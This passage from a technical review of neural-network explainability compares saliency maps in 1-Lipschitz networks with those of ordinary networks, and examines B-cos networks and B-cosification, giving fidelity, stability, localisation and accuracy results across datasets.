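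Serrurier and colleagues prove that the gradient of the best possible solution points along the line between an image and its partner. If the classes are far enough apart, subtracting $f(x)\nabla f(x)$ from the image also moves it exactly onto the decision boundary. For an image with an output of 3, moving 3 units against the gradient brings the output to 0. The gradient therefore correctly predicts the output all the way to the boundary, while in an ordinary network its predictions may fail after a change too small to see. The guarantee covers only this direction, and removing pixels usually moves the image in another. A trained network also only approximates the best solution.

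### Results and pooling in 1-Lipschitz networks

The table gives saliency's μFidelity when noise or zeros replace the removed pixels. In CelebA, a set of portraits, the task is to detect a moustache.

| Dataset | Change in downsampling | Noise, ordinary | Noise, 1-Lipschitz | Zeros, ordinary | Zeros, 1-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | None: both use strided convolutions | −0.001 | 0.156 | 0.034 | 0.246 |
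| CelebA | Average pooling to L2-norm pooling | 0.052 | 0.244 | 0.082 | 0.325 |
| Cats and dogs | Standard ResNet50 to mainly L2-norm pooling | 0.080 | 0.091 | 0.079 | 0.121 |
| ImageNet | Standard ResNet50 to mainly L2-norm pooling | 0.004 | 0.240 | 0.049 | 0.147 |

Saliency improved on every dataset. Replacing max pooling cannot explain the improvement on FashionMNIST, where both networks shrink their feature maps with the same strided convolutions, or on CelebA, where the ordinary network already used average pooling. Saliency improved least on cats and dogs, where the new network replaced max pooling. A change of pooling may contribute to the gain on ImageNet, but large gains occurred on smaller images without one.

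The improvement also does not seem to come from smoother maps, since μFidelity tends to give higher scores to high-frequency ones. Part of it could come from the network being easier to explain by any method. On FashionMNIST with zeros, the score for Integrated Gradients rose from 0.134 to 0.543, well above saliency. The comparison includes no perturbation-based method such as RISE, so it does not show whether saliency caught up with those methods.

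The maps also became more stable. On a scale from 0 (similar images give the same ranking of pixels) to 1 (the rankings are unrelated), saliency improved from 0.91 to 0.59 on FashionMNIST and from 0.74 to 0.60 on ImageNet. Serrurier and colleagues also report that saliency was so close to SmoothGrad in the new networks that averaging over noisy copies is unnecessary. But in the ImageNet test with noise as the filling, saliency scored 0.240 and SmoothGrad only 0.001, so the two maps must differ in some way that affects the result.

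The 1-Lipschitz networks lost practically no accuracy on FashionMNIST, but accuracy fell from 98% to 96% on cats and dogs and from 75% to 67% on ImageNet, where doubling the number of parameters raised it to 70%. Training the 1-Lipschitz networks took three to six times as long as training ordinary ones. On CelebA, the ordinary network found 47% of the moustaches and correctly rejected 99% of the other faces, while the 1-Lipschitz network found 86% and rejected 76%, so the two networks' maps explain classifiers that behave quite differently.

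The gain comes from the constraint, the loss and the new activation together, and these results do not show how much each contributes. Training one network with max pooling and one with L2-norm pooling under the same constraint and loss would isolate the effect of pooling. Muzellec and colleagues expect FORGrad to leave 1-Lipschitz networks unfiltered because these networks already have smooth gradients, but they did not test this.

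### B-cos networks

B-cos networks change the weights in a different way. An ordinary unit computes $w^T x$, which can be large because the weights are large, even if they look nothing like the input. A B-cos unit instead computes

$$f(x) = |\cos(x, w)|^{B-1}\ \hat{w}^T x$$

where $\hat{w}$ is $w$ scaled to a length of 1. With $B = 1$ this is an ordinary linear unit with normalised weights. With $B = 2$, an input at an angle of 60° to the weights produces an output of only a quarter of its length, instead of half. A unit can respond strongly only if its weights point in the same direction as the input, so training pushes the weights to resemble useful patterns in the images. *B-cos Networks* (2022) found that $B$ controls how closely they align.

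The network has no bias terms, so its output exactly equals $W(x)x$, the weighted sum of pixels that its explanations use. The matrix $W(x)$, which Wróbel and colleagues call the effective transformation, differs from the gradient because the gradient also includes the effect of $W(x)$ changing with the image, which they call the operator variation.

Take a unit with $B = 2$, weights (1, 0) and input (1, 1), which gives an output of 0.71.

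| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B-cos contribution | 0.71 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | −0.35 |
| Actual loss when the input is set to zero | 0.71 | −0.29 |

Both methods split the output exactly, but they give the second input different attributions. Its weight is zero, so it contributes nothing to the product, but it still lowers the output by increasing the angle between the input vector and the weight vector. Only the gradient shows this effect. A B-cos explanation therefore summarizes the calculation exactly but does not necessarily predict what happens when pixels are removed.

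In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) convert trained networks into B-cos networks by setting $B$ to 2, removing the biases and continuing training. They measure localisation on mosaics of nine images for convolutional networks, where chance is about 11%, and on mosaics of four for transformers. The table gives the results for ResNet-18.

| Version of ResNet-18 | Accuracy | Localisation |
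|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 21.4% |
| Converted, biases kept | 71.2% | 47.2% |
| Converted, biases removed | 71.5% | 87.6% |
| B-cos from scratch | 68.5% | 87.4% |

Removing the biases alone added 40 percentage points. A bias contributes to the output without belonging to any pixel, so $W(x)x$ omits its contribution, and the network can use biases to produce part of the output that an explanation should attribute to the image. Arya and colleagues do not list pooling among the differences between standard, converted and B-cos networks. Localisation also rose by 33 to 71 percentage points in every other architecture they tested, including vision transformers without max pooling. The alignment, the missing biases and the training that adapts the network to them therefore explain the gain much better than pooling does, and the method was not designed for smoothness.

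In most cases, conversion reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all. Five of the twelve networks, including ResNet-18, became more accurate, although all of them received additional training. The largest drop was from 80.9% to 77.3%, in a ResNet50 that had started from stronger weights.

Localisation is weaker evidence of faithfulness than a removal test. The built-in explanation for the converted ResNet50 and DenseNet-121 located the images better than saliency, Integrated Gradients or Grad-CAM did for the original networks, but this comparison changes the network as well as the method. Wróbel and colleagues compared methods within one B-cos ViT, where the built-in explanation scored 79.7% and gradient times input scored 55.7%. So much of the benefit requires the network's own $W(x)$, and the plain gradient gains less.

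Downsampling still affects these explanations. Cutting an image directly into patches seems to leave grids in them, as strided convolutions did in the chest X-ray networks. The built-in explanation of a B-cos ViT scored 87.7% when the network first applied a few convolutions, eight percentage points more than without them. DAVE added 4.3 points without these convolutions and only 0.8 with them, as one would expect if the patch grid causes part of the difference.
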